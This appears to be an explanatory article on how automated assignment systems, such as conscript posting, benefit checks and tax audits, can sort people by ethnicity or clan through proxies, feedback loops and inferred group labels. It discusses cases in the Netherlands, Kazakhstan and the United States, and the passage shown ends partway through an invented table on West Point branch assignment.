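# Automated assignment by states and armies, and the risk of sorting by clan or ethnicity

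## How an assignment system can sort people by group

An assignment system is a wholly or partly automated procedure that a state uses to decide a person's place, post, duty or treatment. Armies use such systems to choose whom to conscript and which unit each conscript joins. Other authorities use them to decide where a refugee settles, whose benefit claim or tax return to check, and whom to detain.

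Many states that use automated assignment govern several ethnic groups, whose members share descent, language or culture, or are believed by others to share them. An ethnic group may also contain clans, whose members trace their descent to a common ancestor. An assignment system can divide people by ethnicity or clan because an official wanted it to, or without anyone having planned it. In many countries ethnicity and religion are protected attributes, meaning that the law forbids unequal treatment based on them, so it matters a good deal how group membership comes to affect the result.

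### From a file to a posting

Assignment systems mostly use records (age, schooling, address, health), test results and sometimes the person's own preferences. The Swedish Defence Conscription and Assessment Agency sends young people a questionnaire, then calls some of them to a muster. In a brochure, the agency tells them that their results there will determine which training they do. It planned to muster 30,000 people in 2025 and enlist 8,500.

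The simplest way to assign people from such a file is to apply a fixed rule. The Swedish Armed Forces counted anyone who had ever been diagnosed with autism as unfit, whatever their symptoms, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Automatic exclusion of persons with autism spectrum diagnose*. The country's equality ombudsman sued over the rule, seeking 45,000 kronor for one man. South Korea uses a merit list for technical posts in its air force, ranking applicants by a combined score for qualifications and licences. For ordinary airmen, it planned a random computer lottery from 2026, as Asia Business Daily reported. A matching algorithm pairs people with places based on their preferences, their priorities and the number of places. A machine-learning model estimates from past cases how well someone would do in a post, or how likely they are to have broken a rule. Officials usually receive the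 second estimate as a risk score, a number or flag that marks a person for a closer look.

The system produces either a recommendation, which an official can reject, or a decision that takes effect unless somebody overturns it. The difference matters less when the official lacks the time, information or standing to disagree. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) ran an experiment in which hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany received advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow advice from a system that was not programmed for fairness as from one that was. Conscription officers might behave differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be less likely to follow such advice.

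### Four routes into the result

Group membership can enter through a recorded field, an inference, a proxy, or a goal that refers to the group.

The most direct way for a system to sort people by group is to use a recorded field, such as nationality. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), the authorities in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal used nationality, including dual nationality, to decide who was high risk and faced intensive checks. Someone has to choose to include the field, so this kind of sorting is deliberate, even when that person means no harm.

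Where a file doesn't record a person's group, software can guess it from their name, face or way of speaking. Guessing from names now takes very little effort, since language models can do it without being trained for the task. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gave models a full name and a place and asked for the person's group. The best model reached 83.8% accuracy on US voter files, compared with 78.0% for an established method based on census tables of surnames and neighbourhoods. Some models that anyone can download and run were nearly as accurate as the best.

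The method works in several countries, but its accuracy varies widely. An earlier study, Dasanaike's *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), tested it on Lebanese voters from seven religious sects, where random guessing would score about 14%. The best model scored 64.3% overall, but 97.4% for Armenian Orthodox voters and 12.2% for Roman Catholics, whose names may overlap with those of other Christians. For caste in India, accuracy was 74.0% on land records from Bihar and 57.0% on village heads in Rajasthan, whose names lack consistent caste markers. In Uganda, the estimated shares of ten ethnic groups came within 3.3 percentage points of the census, though this does not show that the individual guesses were right. Photographs seem to add little where names are informative. On a set of US local officials, a method that combined names and photographs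 scored 88.8%, while name and city alone scored 90.4%. Dasanaike built these tools for social scientists. A ministry could run the same prompt on a list of conscripts, though it would have to do so deliberately.

A proxy is a recorded fact, such as a birthplace, surname or school, that predicts group membership well enough to stand in for it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system uses postcodes to predict who will fail to repay a loan. The bank's data don't include skin colour, but postcodes still indicate it where people of different colours live in different places. Researchers call this a redundant encoding. An organisation that wants to discriminate can deliberately choose a proxy to conceal what it is doing, which lawyers call masking. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025)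 judges that discrimination by proxy is probably more often accidental.

The best-documented accident of this kind in a public agency is also Dutch. From 2012 to 2023 the student-finance agency, DUO, scored students who received a grant for living away from home, to find those who still lived with their parents. The profile used only type of education, age and distance to the parents' address, and gave more points to vocational students, younger students and those registered near their parents. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit, supplemented outside research that DUO had commissioned and compared the profile's outcomes with figures on students' origins. The profile marked students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, mainly because of the education and distance criteria.

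DUO's profile produced only a recommendation. Staff then went through the list by hand and chose whom to visit, and the gap grew to 6.2 times at that step. Even among students the profile had put in the same high-risk class, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to face a check. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and did not establish how the gap arose. It named the working instructions as one possible source, since they exempted student houses from visits, for example, but treated registration with relatives as a reason for one. The foundation used "bias" to mean a measured disproportion and expressly did not imply intent. Blanchard and Bruun (2024) report in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* that governments negotiating over autonomous weapons still disagree about whether the word covers intended as well as unintended effects.

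The remaining way a system can sort people by group is through the goal it is given. A quota names the group explicitly. Indian law, for example, reserves certain parliamentary seats for candidates from the Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes. Armies can have softer goals of this kind. *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense* (Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues, 2023) lists three equity goals of the US military, one of which is that the force should represent the demographics of the country. Anyone who tunes a system to that goal has to take group membership into account somewhere. Sorting of this kind is deliberate and often protective.

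Goals that mention no group can also skew results by group, even if nobody intends it. The US tax authority does not record race, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Among people who claim a tax credit for low earners, much of the gap came from the choice to look for overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. In simulations where audits were chosen to find the most unpaid tax in total, Black claimants faced fewer audits than other claimants.

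### The infantry: an invented example

In a hypothetical case, an army takes in 1,000 conscripts, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. A rule sends everyone without technical schooling to the infantry and everyone else to technical posts. 25% of group A and 60% of group B lack technical schooling.

| | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conscripts | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Infantry (no technical schooling) | 200 | 120 | 37.5% |
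| Technical posts | 600 | 80 | 11.8% |

A conscript from group B is 2.4 times as likely as one from group A to end up in the infantry, even though no program or clerk has read an ethnicity field. The rule is reasonable, since an army wants trained people in technical posts. But if B's villages have no technical college, the rule makes conscripts from B less likely to get those posts.

Sorting like this might entrench division. If the infantry takes most of the casualties, group B's families lose more of their children, and if technical posts lead to promotion and civilian jobs, group A gets more of both. Conscripts who serve apart also have fewer chances to get to know each other, though how much contact changes attitudes has to be tested by experiment.

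### Feedback from past postings

Suppose next year's intake has the same makeup, and the army replaces the rule with a model trained on the 1,000 postings above. The training file records each conscript's home district but not their schooling, and A and B live in different districts. In the file, 60% of the people from B's districts went to the infantry, compared with 25% of those from A's. The model ranks the new conscripts by the share of people from their district who went to the infantry, and the army fills its 320 infantry places from the top of the ranking. It takes all 200 conscripts from B, including the 80 with technical schooling, and then 120 from A. B's share of the infantry rises from 37.5% to 62.5%.

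A model trained on that second year would learn an infantry rate of 100% for people from B's districts and 15% for people from A's. It would have no recent record of anyone from B in a technical post to correct this pattern. The loop does not have to get worse each time. If the file had included schooling, the model could have copied the old rule and kept B at 37.5%.

Real systems have the same feedback loop. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a study of software for sorting complaints to New York City, warns that coverage can progressively shrink in the areas where the city already follows up least, because engineers train later models on records the deployed model generates. Where people can choose not to apply, their choices may also feed the loop. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes selection decisions that change who applies next time, until one group may vanish from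 the pool of candidates.

Algorithm Audit found what it called a magnifying-glass effect in the Dutch student checks. DUO looked hardest at students with a non-European background and therefore found most of the misuse among them. Lucas Haitsma, who researches algorithms and discrimination, told the broadcaster NOS that such findings then seem to confirm the suspicion that prompted the checks (DutchNews.nl, 2023). It is unknown whether these students misused the grant more often, because DUO's random sample was too small to establish this.

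The usual way to check such a system is to select some cases at random. The US tax authority audits some returns at random, and Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of those audits to test what other selection policies would have found. *Scaling the Queue* proposes following up a random sample of low-priority complaints and running regular demographic audits, with retraining when disparities pass a set threshold. An army could likewise post a small share of conscripts at random. This would misplace some of them, but the army would learn whether the model had been right about the rest.

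### Deleting the ethnicity field

When reporters asked DUO about its checks in 2023, a spokesman said the agency did not know students' backgrounds and did not select on them. Both statements can be true, but the gap still existed. Computer scientists call leaving out such attributes "fairness through unawareness". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls it ineffective because other features still encode the removed attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) makes the same point about postcodes, surnames and occupations, and notes that common methods of finding proxies can miss one that works for only part of a group.

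The data in the infantry example has no ethnicity field. The army could delete the proxy, schooling, but it also uses schooling to identify who can repair a radar. If it ignored schooling and filled every post at random, B would make up about 20% of the infantry, and about 218 of the 680 technical posts would go to people without technical training. Home district is easier to drop because it is a poor guide to anyone's skills. Most real fields are more useful than home district for judging skills, but less useful than schooling.

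Deleting the group label also makes the disparity harder to detect, because nobody can work out the figure of 37.5% without knowing who belongs to B. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DUO used the Dutch profile for more than ten years and scored over 350,000 students with it before the government apologised in 2024 and set aside EUR 61 million in compensation. Investigators at first had to guess students' backgrounds from their last names, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). They got firm numbers only when the national statistics office supplied them. The American tax researchers had to infer race from names and addresses, which is one reason their estimate is a range.

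A state needs to know people's ethnicity to check its assignments for ethnic bias, but it can also use that record to sort them. Inferring ethnicity from names poses the same problem, because a program that helps auditors find disparities would also help officials create them. The Dutch arrangement partly addressed this by having the statistics office keep the individual data and release only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten. European data-protection law also restricts the collection of ethnic data, with a possible narrow exception in the EU AI Act for detecting bias.

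Holstege and colleagues tried to detect skew without using the group label. Their program divided the students of 2014 into clusters by the profile's own three criteria and searched for clusters with unusually many high-risk flags. The profile had flagged 50% of the students in one cluster, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. The program had no data on the students' backgrounds, so official totals were needed to estimate that 41% of that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others. An army could use such a method to detect a skew, but would still need outside data to learn which group it works against.

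Cabreros and colleagues do not think that leaving personnel decisions to people alone would be preferable, because an organisation can audit an algorithm and constrain it to meet a formal measure of fairness. This is the main argument for using software, and it is a good one where somebody holds the group data and is willing to check it for bias. Otherwise, an algorithm's bias can go unnoticed for as long as a clerk's.

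### When the state does the assigning

An employer can make all of these mistakes, but a rejected applicant can try another firm. The Swedish Defence Conscription and Assessment Agency calls conscription "an obligation for the ones that are summoned". Conscription also reaches across a whole generation. Estonia's Military Service Act, published in the official gazette Riigi Teataja, makes men aged 17 to 27 liable to call-up. Carsten Orwat, a German technology researcher, writes in Ozkul's collection *Artificial Intelligence and Ethnic, Religious, and Gender-Based Discrimination* (2024) that when many offices rely on one system, even a low error rate can amount to systematic discrimination against a large part of the population. Orwat also cites the German constitutional principle that the state may not make a human being a mere object of its action.

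States also have reasons for secrecy that most employers lack. The US tax authority keeps its selection methods confidential so that taxpayers cannot game them. Sweden's social insurance agency refused to give the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports its risk model's code, list of inputs or recent fairness evaluations. Fear of gaming is a fair reason to withhold the inputs but a weak one for withholding results by demographic group, since people cannot change their origins to avoid a check. The Swedish agency declined to explain how publishing those results would help anyone evade investigation.

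Assignment can be done openly. When South Korea chose 1,870 conscripts by lottery to serve alongside US forces, an outside expert explained the checks on the program to the audience, and six attendees picked at random typed in the starting numbers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Military Manpower Administration Advances Selection by 2 Months*. A lottery is easy to run in public because it has no criteria for anyone to exploit.

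Appeals are a weak remedy for skew between groups. A conscript from B sees only their own posting letter, which doesn't show how the army treated everyone else. Yet Orwat notes that people who complain of discrimination must usually first show evidence that they fared worse than others in a comparable position, even where the burden of proof then shifts to the other side. DUO upheld students' objections equally often whatever their origin, but 79 to 85% of the students who objected in the years Algorithm Audit examined had a non-European background.

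## Kazakhstan: AI recommendations on where conscripts serve

Kazakhstan's defence ministry has a system, Sarbaz-AI, that recommends a branch of the armed forces for each conscript. A draft board of local officials makes the final decision.

The recommendations could affect tens of thousands of people a year. Astakhov reported in *How Many Conscripts Kazakhstan Plans To Draft This Spring* that the ministry planned to call up more than 21,000 people in the spring of 2026 and about 20,000 in the autumn. Just over half of the spring intake would join the Armed Forces, and the rest would go to other formations, including the National Guard and the border service. About 30% of the country's military personnel are conscripts, and the others serve under contract.

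Kazakhs make up about 70% of the population and Russians about 15%, with smaller groups such as Uzbeks, Ukrainians and Uyghurs. These groups are unevenly spread, with many Russians living in the north and most Uzbeks in the south. Kazakhs also belong to clans, which have historical home territories.

### Three accounts of the inputs

The ministry's descriptions of the system's inputs have varied. Fakti's *Kazakhstan will distribute conscripts using artificial intelligence* (2025) dates the first description to July 2025, when the software was still a plan. Tengrinews' *AI to help determine military placement for conscripts in Kazakhstan* reports that Darkhan Akhmediyev, the deputy defence minister for digitalisation, said the software would use data such as place of birth, education, marital status, height and weight. The ministry expected to introduce it by the end of 2025.

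In June 2026 Akhmediyev told reporters that Sarbaz-AI analyses citizens' skills and competencies, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Wants AI To Help Assign Conscripts To Military Units*. In September the ministry announced that draft boards had started using AI. This time it listed body measurements and level of education as the inputs (Белоусова, 2026, *Судьбы казахстанских призывников решают при помощи ИИ*). The ministry didn't use the name Sarbaz-AI in that announcement, but it described the same task.

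The June and September accounts may both be true, since officials often shorten a list for the press, but they imply rather different systems. A program that analyses skills can presumably distinguish a welder from a lorry driver, which is impossible using only height, weight and schooling.

Birthplace is the more important discrepancy, because it could be a proxy for ethnicity or clan. It appears in the 2025 plan but in neither of the later accounts. The ministry may have dropped it or may just not have mentioned it. Of the inputs on the three lists, it would most need explaining.

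The ministry's accounts also leave open whether the software follows fixed rules or learns from earlier postings, whose skew it could then copy.

### From registration to the unit

Since 28 October 2025, the ministry has automatically registered young men when they turn 17, before they are old enough to serve (Pak, 2025, *Kazakhstan to Automatically Register 17-Year-Olds for Military Service*). Its system uses state databases to create an electronic card with each person's identification number, name, date and place of birth, education, marital status, driving licence and registered address. It also checks health records and any criminal cases. The ministry therefore has every young man's birthplace on file, whether or not Sarbaz-AI uses it. Pak does not list ethnicity among the data collected.

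The later steps follow the Government of Kazakhstan's *Правила организации и проведения призыва граждан Республики Казахстан на воинскую службу* (2025), the conscription rules approved on 31 December 2025 as decree 1198. The decree does not mention AI, so the software has to fit into a procedure designed for officials.

Twice a year, in the weeks before each draft, district defence offices gather information on the health, work, education, family, driving licences and criminal offences of the men they may call up. Each office then sends the regional department a list proposing a branch for each man. Recruiters from the forces and the security services may take part in this selection, and the State Guard Service and the border service get priority.

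After a medical examination, the district draft board decides whether to call the man up, defer him or exempt him. A deputy head of the local administration chairs the board, which also includes the local military chief, a police representative and a senior health official. Under paragraph 23 of the rules, the board assigns conscripts to branches according to their health, body measurements, education, specialty and profession. The ministry says AI now provides recommendations for these assignments.

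Paragraph 23 does not mention ethnicity, birthplace or marital status. Some of its provisions are specific enough for a simple program to apply:

- The airborne troops take the physically strongest men with at least secondary education, and sports parachutists first.
- Graduates in mathematics, physics or engineering economics go to radar, anti-aircraft missile or signals units.
- Graduates in farm mechanisation or electrification go to units that include tank, aviation and anti-aircraft missile forces.
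- Workers from factories that make rockets, aircraft, armoured vehicles or radio equipment go to the matching branches.

Like the schooling rule in the invented infantry example, these provisions could still produce ethnic differences, for instance if fewer young people in one region study physics.

The paragraph's provision on the National Guard excludes men with a criminal record and men whose close relatives have unspent convictions, meaning convictions that the law still counts against the relative. A man's posting therefore depends partly on what his family has done. The provision does not sort by clan, because it covers only close relatives, but it affects large families more. If, to take invented figures, each close relative had a 2% chance of an unspent conviction, independently of the others, a man with five close relatives would have about a 10% chance of exclusion because of them,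 and a man with ten would have about an 18% chance. If family size or conviction rates differ between ethnic groups, the provision will also affect the National Guard's ethnic makeup.

The men the board selects travel to a regional assembly point, where staff compare their files with the ministry's database. Psychologists test them, partly to find the most suitable unit, but the findings are only advisory. A representative of the receiving unit then interviews each man. Staff have up to three days to form the men into teams that travel together to a unit. They may keep a reserve of up to 20% in case someone has to be replaced.

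The interview sheet includes a question about which branch the man would like to serve in, but the district board has already assigned him to one by then. A pilot called SARBAZ+ may give conscripts a say earlier. It began with 150 conscripts in one air-defence unit near Almaty, according to ttc.kz's *New format of compulsory military service SARBAZ+ is launched in Kazakhstan*, and the ministry expects that conscripts will eventually choose a unit themselves. Letting them choose could improve the match between people and posts, but it could also lead friends from the same town to pick the same unit.

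The General Staff's annual call-up plan may affect the ethnic makeup of units more than Sarbaz-AI's recommendations do. The plan has a row for each unit and columns for regions and the largest cities. In each cell, the staff enters how many conscripts that region or city will send, along with their team number and departure date. If the plan fills a unit from only one or two regions, the unit will be regionally uniform even if the software's recommendations are unbiased.

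### Nationality on the name lists

Decree 1198 includes the forms that officials must fill in. Two of the forms for conscripts have a column headed "nationality", which in post-Soviet records means a person's ethnic group rather than citizenship. A similar list for reservists called up for training has the same column.

| Step | Form | Where the man will serve | Nationality column |
|---|---|---|---|
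| Preliminary study | List of men studied (appendix 3) | Proposed branch | No |
| District board | Record of the meeting (appendix 5) | Not recorded | No |
| Transfer to the assembly point | Name list (appendix 9) | Team, and later the unit | Yes |
| Interview | Interview sheet (appendix 10) | Acceptance into a team, or refusal | No |
| Handover to the unit | Name list (appendix 11) | Unit | Yes |

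The list in appendix 9 records each conscript's nationality in the same row as his team number. Staff at the assembly point later add his unit to that row. The regional department and the district office each keep a copy of the list. The list in appendix 11 goes with the conscripts to their unit, so the unit's officers learn each man's recorded ethnicity on the day they collect him.

A conscript's ethnicity therefore goes with his file, and an official who wanted to sort men by ethnic group would have the information, but this is not evidence that anyone does so. The column may be left over from Soviet practice. Neither the ministry's statements nor the decree indicates that Sarbaz-AI reads it. The form on which district offices first propose a branch has no ethnicity column, and the Government of Kazakhstan (2026) did not add one when it reissued the form in June 2026. A program could still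 guess many conscripts' ethnicity from their names, which are on every list.

The interview sheet in appendix 10 includes a question about membership of unregistered political or youth organisations and of "non-traditional religious movements". The unit's representative writes down the answer and then recommends accepting or refusing the conscript. Under the rules, the interview result is not a ground for refusal, yet the sheet has a space for refusing someone on "objective" grounds that have a basis in law. These provisions are hard to reconcile, and a conscript from a small religious community could reasonably worry about how an officer will read his answer.

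None of the forms has a field for clan.

### Zhuz and clan

Kazakhs traditionally divide themselves into three groupings called zhuz, usually translated as "hordes". The Senior zhuz comes from the south and south-east, the Middle zhuz from the centre, north and east, and the Junior zhuz from the west. Each zhuz contains tribes, such as the Dulat in the Senior, the Argyn in the Middle and the Adai in the Junior, and the tribes divide into clans, or *ru*. Membership passes from father to child. By custom, Kazakhs should know their paternal ancestors back seven generations and should not marry anyone who shares one of them. A few lineages, including descendants of Genghis Khan, stand outside the three zhuz.

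Scholars disagree about how much clan membership affects who gets a post. The political scientist Edward Schatz argued in *Modern Clan Politics* (2004) that Soviet rule had accidentally kept clans alive. Goods and jobs were scarce, so people relied on relatives to get them, and the authorities could not easily police clan identity because outsiders could not see it. Schatz found that clan ties still helped people get positions after independence, while the leadership also tried to keep a balance between the zhuz.

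Pauline Jones Luong, also a political scientist, gave clans a much smaller role. Jones Luong argued in *Institutional Change and Political Continuity in Post-Soviet Central Asia* (2002) that Soviet administration had made the region the main political loyalty of Central Asian elites, ahead of tribe or clan. Other sceptics object that people use "clan" loosely for any group of allies around a powerful patron, including unrelated colleagues and business partners. An official who promotes a former classmate from the same town, for example, may be mistaken for a clan loyalist.

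Both books are more than twenty years old and concern politicians and officials, so neither shows that clan affects where conscripts serve. Patrons also have less reason to interfere with a conscript's posting than with a general's appointment, which is much more valuable. The exception may be sought-after places in the State Guard Service or close to home, where recruiters have some discretion.

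The disagreement affects how worrying it would be for the software to use birthplace. If Schatz is right, birthplace is a rough proxy for zhuz, and it becomes less accurate as people move to Almaty and Astana. If Jones Luong is right, the loyalties that matter divide by region, so software that used birthplace would sort people directly by those loyalties. The General Staff's regional quotas would raise the same concern even without software.

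Hazing is the other reason it matters who serves with whom. In the Soviet army, older conscripts abused younger ones, and men from the same region or ethnic group formed cliques, known as *zemlyachestvo*, for protection or to dominate others. *In the Line of Duty* (Olzhbaekova, 2026) describes senior conscripts intimidating new recruits in today's Kazakh army. It cites a September 2025 survey in which 37.8% of respondents considered violence and informal power structures in the army excessive. It also reports that 259 servicemen died across the armed forces and other security agencies between 2020 and 2022. The causes of such deaths vary, and families often dispute the official explanation. None of this shows whether the army has ethnic or regional cliques, because it does not identify victims and abusers by origin.

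From 2027, conscripts will spend six months at a training centre and six in a unit, a change the government is making partly to reduce hazing, according to Rakhimzhanov (2026), in *Kazakhstan Military Training Overhauled with New Drone Forces Planned*. The armed forces will also get military counsellors and an ombudsman. If officials wait until the end of training to choose a man's unit, they can consider six months of training results as well as his civilian file. An ombudsman who received complaints from every unit could also find out whether abuse follows ethnic or regional lines, provided someone recorded ethnicity and region.

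### The AI law

Kazakhstan's general law on AI took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"*. The law itself, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains no general exemption for defence. Its one relevant carve-out only excuses "special state bodies" from sharing data with the national AI platform and from building datasets according to the state's data-management requirements. Decree 1198 lists these bodies, which include the State Guard Service, separately from the Armed Forces. On a plain reading, the law therefore covers the defence ministry and Sarbaz-AI.

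Article 6 prohibits AI systems from discriminating by origin, race, nationality, language, religion or place of residence, among other grounds. "Origin" would presumably include clan. The principle is broad, but the more detailed provisions would give a conscript less protection.

It is unclear whether the law gives conscripts a right to information about automated processing and how to object to it. The law gives this right to "the user, in relation to whom decisions are made", but it defines a user as someone who uses an AI system to perform a function or task. In the draft, that person is a member of the board, not the conscript. The same doubt applies to the user's right to an explanation, which also depends partly on a user agreement that a conscript is unlikely to have. He can complain about the board's decision through the ordinary administrative procedure, but he may not know that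 the board used software in making it.

The law's risk classes also fit Sarbaz-AI poorly. Whoever owns or holds a system classifies it as minimal, medium or high risk according to what would happen if it broke down or stopped working. If Sarbaz-AI stopped working, the boards could go back to reading files, so the ministry could plausibly put it in a low class. The definition does not cover the more serious danger that the system works without interruption and recommends worse posts for one group. On a separate autonomy scale, Sarbaz-AI appears to belong in the lowest category, which is for systems that only recommend while a person always makes the final choice.

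The law also bans some systems outright, including those that use biometric data to infer race or religion in order to discriminate. Nothing suggests that the ministry uses conscripts' height and weight, which are bodily data, to infer ethnicity.

The law requires an audit only if the owner wants the system on an official list of trusted high-risk systems. Auditors must check the quality and lawfulness of the training data, and whether the system has any banned functions. The law does not expressly require them to compare results across ethnic groups.

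### What an outside audit would need

An auditor would first need the full list of inputs for the version in use, which would show whether birthplace is one of them, and an explanation of how the software turns those inputs into a recommendation. If the software learned from earlier postings, the auditor would also need the records of those postings.

The form for the district board's meetings has columns for health complaints, the medical finding and the decision on call-up, but none for the software's advice or the branch the board chose. Unless the ministry's database stores both, nobody can work out how often boards reject the advice, or for which conscripts. A study of the software's output alone could also miss a disparity that arises when the boards decide, as one did at the staff stage of the Dutch student checks.

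An independent body could calculate the ethnic makeup of every unit without collecting new data, because the completed lists from appendix 9 already link each man's nationality to his unit. It should compare men with similar education, fitness and training within each region, because the General Staff's quotas would otherwise distort the results. Comparing these lists with those from drafts before the boards began using AI would show whether the pattern changed. The National Guard needs a separate check of how many men from each ethnic group the rule on relatives excludes.

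Clan is harder to check because the forms do not record it. Auditors could use birthplace as a rough substitute, or survey conscripts anonymously after their posting. About 1,100 randomly chosen respondents in a branch would be enough to estimate each zhuz's share of that branch to within roughly three percentage points. Individual clans are much smaller and would need larger samples. The survey team would have to keep the answers from the ministry, which could otherwise use them to sort conscripts by clan.

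## United States: test scores, merit lists and machine ranking of soldiers

The US armed forces have used deferments, aptitude tests, lotteries, merit lists and now machine learning to decide who serves and in which job. Race has rarely been a formal criterion since the forces desegregated in the 1950s, but some of these methods have produced large racial differences.

### The Vietnam-era draft and Project 100,000

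During the Vietnam War, American men had to register at 18. A local board of civilian volunteers then decided whether each man was available for the draft. Boards deferred full-time college students and, for much of the war, many graduate students, fathers and men in jobs the government considered essential. A student could put off service for four years and then seek a deferment on other grounds. The draft rarely took men over 26.

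None of these rules mentioned race, but they favoured families who could afford college. The local boards that applied them were also nearly all white. *In Pursuit of Equity* (1967), the report of a commission appointed by President Johnson, found that 1.3% of board members were Black. The armed forces rejected Black men much more often than white men, largely because of the aptitude test, but the draft took about 30% of qualified Black men and 19% of qualified white men.

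The Armed Forces Qualification Test ranked each man on a percentile scale. The law barred men below the 10th percentile. The services could take those between the 10th and 30th, and they raised or lowered the requirements for this group according to how many men they needed. Other tests helped determine each recruit's job. Good scores in electronics or mechanics could qualify a recruit for technical training, and men without them were more likely to end up in the infantry. The scores partly reflected schooling, and many Black recruits had attended segregated and poorly funded schools.

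In 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, started Project 100,000, under which the services accepted men they would previously have turned down, most of them for low test scores. The project was named after the number of men it was meant to bring in each year, and it took in about 350,000 by the end of 1971. McNamara presented it as a way to give poor men training and a better start in civilian life. It also supplied soldiers for the growing war in Vietnam while college students kept their deferments.

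Lawrence Baskir and William Strauss reported in *Chance and Circumstance* (1978) that 41% of the men who entered through the project in its first two years were Black, compared with roughly a tenth of the armed forces. About 40% of the project's men trained for combat, compared with 25% across the services. These figures show that changing a test threshold, without any reference to race, brought in a heavily Black group of recruits whom the services then sent disproportionately to combat. They don't establish whether Black men in the project went to combat units more often than white men in it.

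The effect on deaths is harder to isolate. Black soldiers made up about a fifth of the army's combat deaths in 1965 and 1966, but about 12% of American deaths over the whole war, close to their share of young men. Many of those who died in the early years had volunteered for airborne and other infantry units, so the draft and the tests explain only part of the early figure.

In December 1969 the government introduced a draft lottery that set the order of call by birth date, with low numbers called first. Officials mixed the capsules containing the dates badly, and men born in December received an average number of about 122, when a fair draw would have given about 183. Birthdays hardly differ by race, so the mistake favoured no ethnic group. But until 1971, when Congress ended student deferments for new students, the lottery set the order only among men without deferments.

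### Registration and the lottery in 2026

The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973, but men still have to register in case the draft returns. A December 2025 law shifts that responsibility to the Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft. From 19 December 2026, the agency must register men under 26 using data from other federal agencies. Most of the country already registers men automatically in some form, for instance when they get a driving licence, according to ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026). The agency expects to spend about $6 million building the new system.

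The agency is behind schedule. It sent a proposed rule to the White House on 30 March 2026 (Military Times, *Automatic registration for US military draft eligible men to begin in December*, 2026) and withdrew it on 23 July without explanation. The legal start date has not changed. Hasbrouck (2026), in *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration*, points out that new registration forms alone need public comment periods of 60 and then 30 days. Hasbrouck, who campaigns against the draft, guesses that the agency withdrew the rule for fear of a political backlash. On 27 November the agency had still published no details of the programme, according to *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft* (2026), a flyer by the anti-draft group Committee Opposed to Militarism and the Draft.

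The agency also wants a computer simulation of a national mobilisation. In its request to suppliers, it admitted relying on manual analysis, outdated assumptions and old datasets that do not fully reflect modern demographics (reported in Peck (2026), *Selective Service System wants to wargame the draft*). A simulation could test whether call-up letters would reach some groups less often than others, for example because young men in one group move house more often or are less likely to have a driving licence. The published wording does not indicate that the agency plans such a test.

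If Congress and the president brought back the draft, the agency would hold a lottery in public. Selective Service System's *Lottery* describes the procedure:

1. Staff load one machine with a ball for each day of the year and another with balls numbered 1 to 365, or 366 if the men were born in a leap year. Observers certify that every ball is there.
2. They draw one ball from each machine and pair them. If 4 August comes out with 32, men born on that day are thirty-second in line.
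3. They repeat this until every birthday has a number.
4. The agency calls men who turn 20 that year, starting with number 1, until it has met the military's quota. If it runs out of 20-year-olds, it moves on to men turning 21, and so on up to 25.

The draw does not depend on race, schooling, wealth or home district, so it is about as neutral between groups as a selection method can be. But it is neutral only among the men on the register, and a later medical examination, aptitude test or generous deferment could skew the result again, as deferments did in 1970.

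The military might also want particular skills. Hasbrouck reports that the agency's January 2026 exercise gave priority to a draft of specialists, possibly including welders, linguists and network technicians, men and women, up to age 45. Ethnic groups are unevenly spread across such occupations, so a draft of specialists would not be neutral between them as the lottery is, even if the agency drew names at random within each trade.

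The register holds some facts that relate to origin. In *Comments to the Selective Service System on Systems of Records Notice*, the privacy organisation EPIC and seven other groups list birth dates, citizenship and immigration status, Social Security numbers and addresses, but not race. They object to a plan to share records with immigration officials, whose policy is to refuse citizenship to men who knowingly failed to register. Automatic registration might protect immigrants from that penalty, since fewer would fail to register. It would also give the government a more complete list of young immigrant men and their addresses, which it could use for purposes other than a draft.

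### How West Point cadets get their branch

The army sorts new officers differently. Each year it assigns graduating cadets to a branch, such as infantry or aviation, which is their first occupation and shapes much of their career. *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design* (Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez, 2021) reports that 70% of new officers are placed through two centralised systems, one for the military academy at West Point and one for the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) at civilian universities.

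Cadets are first ranked on a merit list that combines academic, physical and military scores. In the simplest assignment system, the top cadet gets their first choice of branch, the next cadet gets their favorite branch that still has places, and so on. Economists call this serial dictatorship. In the following invented example, six cadets compete for two places in each of three branches.

| Merit rank | Order of preference | Places left before the choice | Result |
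|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aviation, cyber, infantry | 2 aviation, 2 cyber, 2 infantry | Aviation |
| 2 | Infantry, aviation, cyber | 1 aviation, 2 cyber, 2 infantry | Infantry |
| 3 | Aviation, infantry, cyber | 1 aviation, 2 cyber, 1 infantry | Aviation |
| 4 | Aviation, cyber, infantry | 0 aviation, 2 cyber, 1 infantry | Cyber |
| 5 | Cyber, aviation, infantry | 0 aviation, 1 cyber, 1 infantry | Cyber |
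| 6 | Cyber, aviation, infantry | 0 aviation, 0 cyber, 1 infantry | Infantry |

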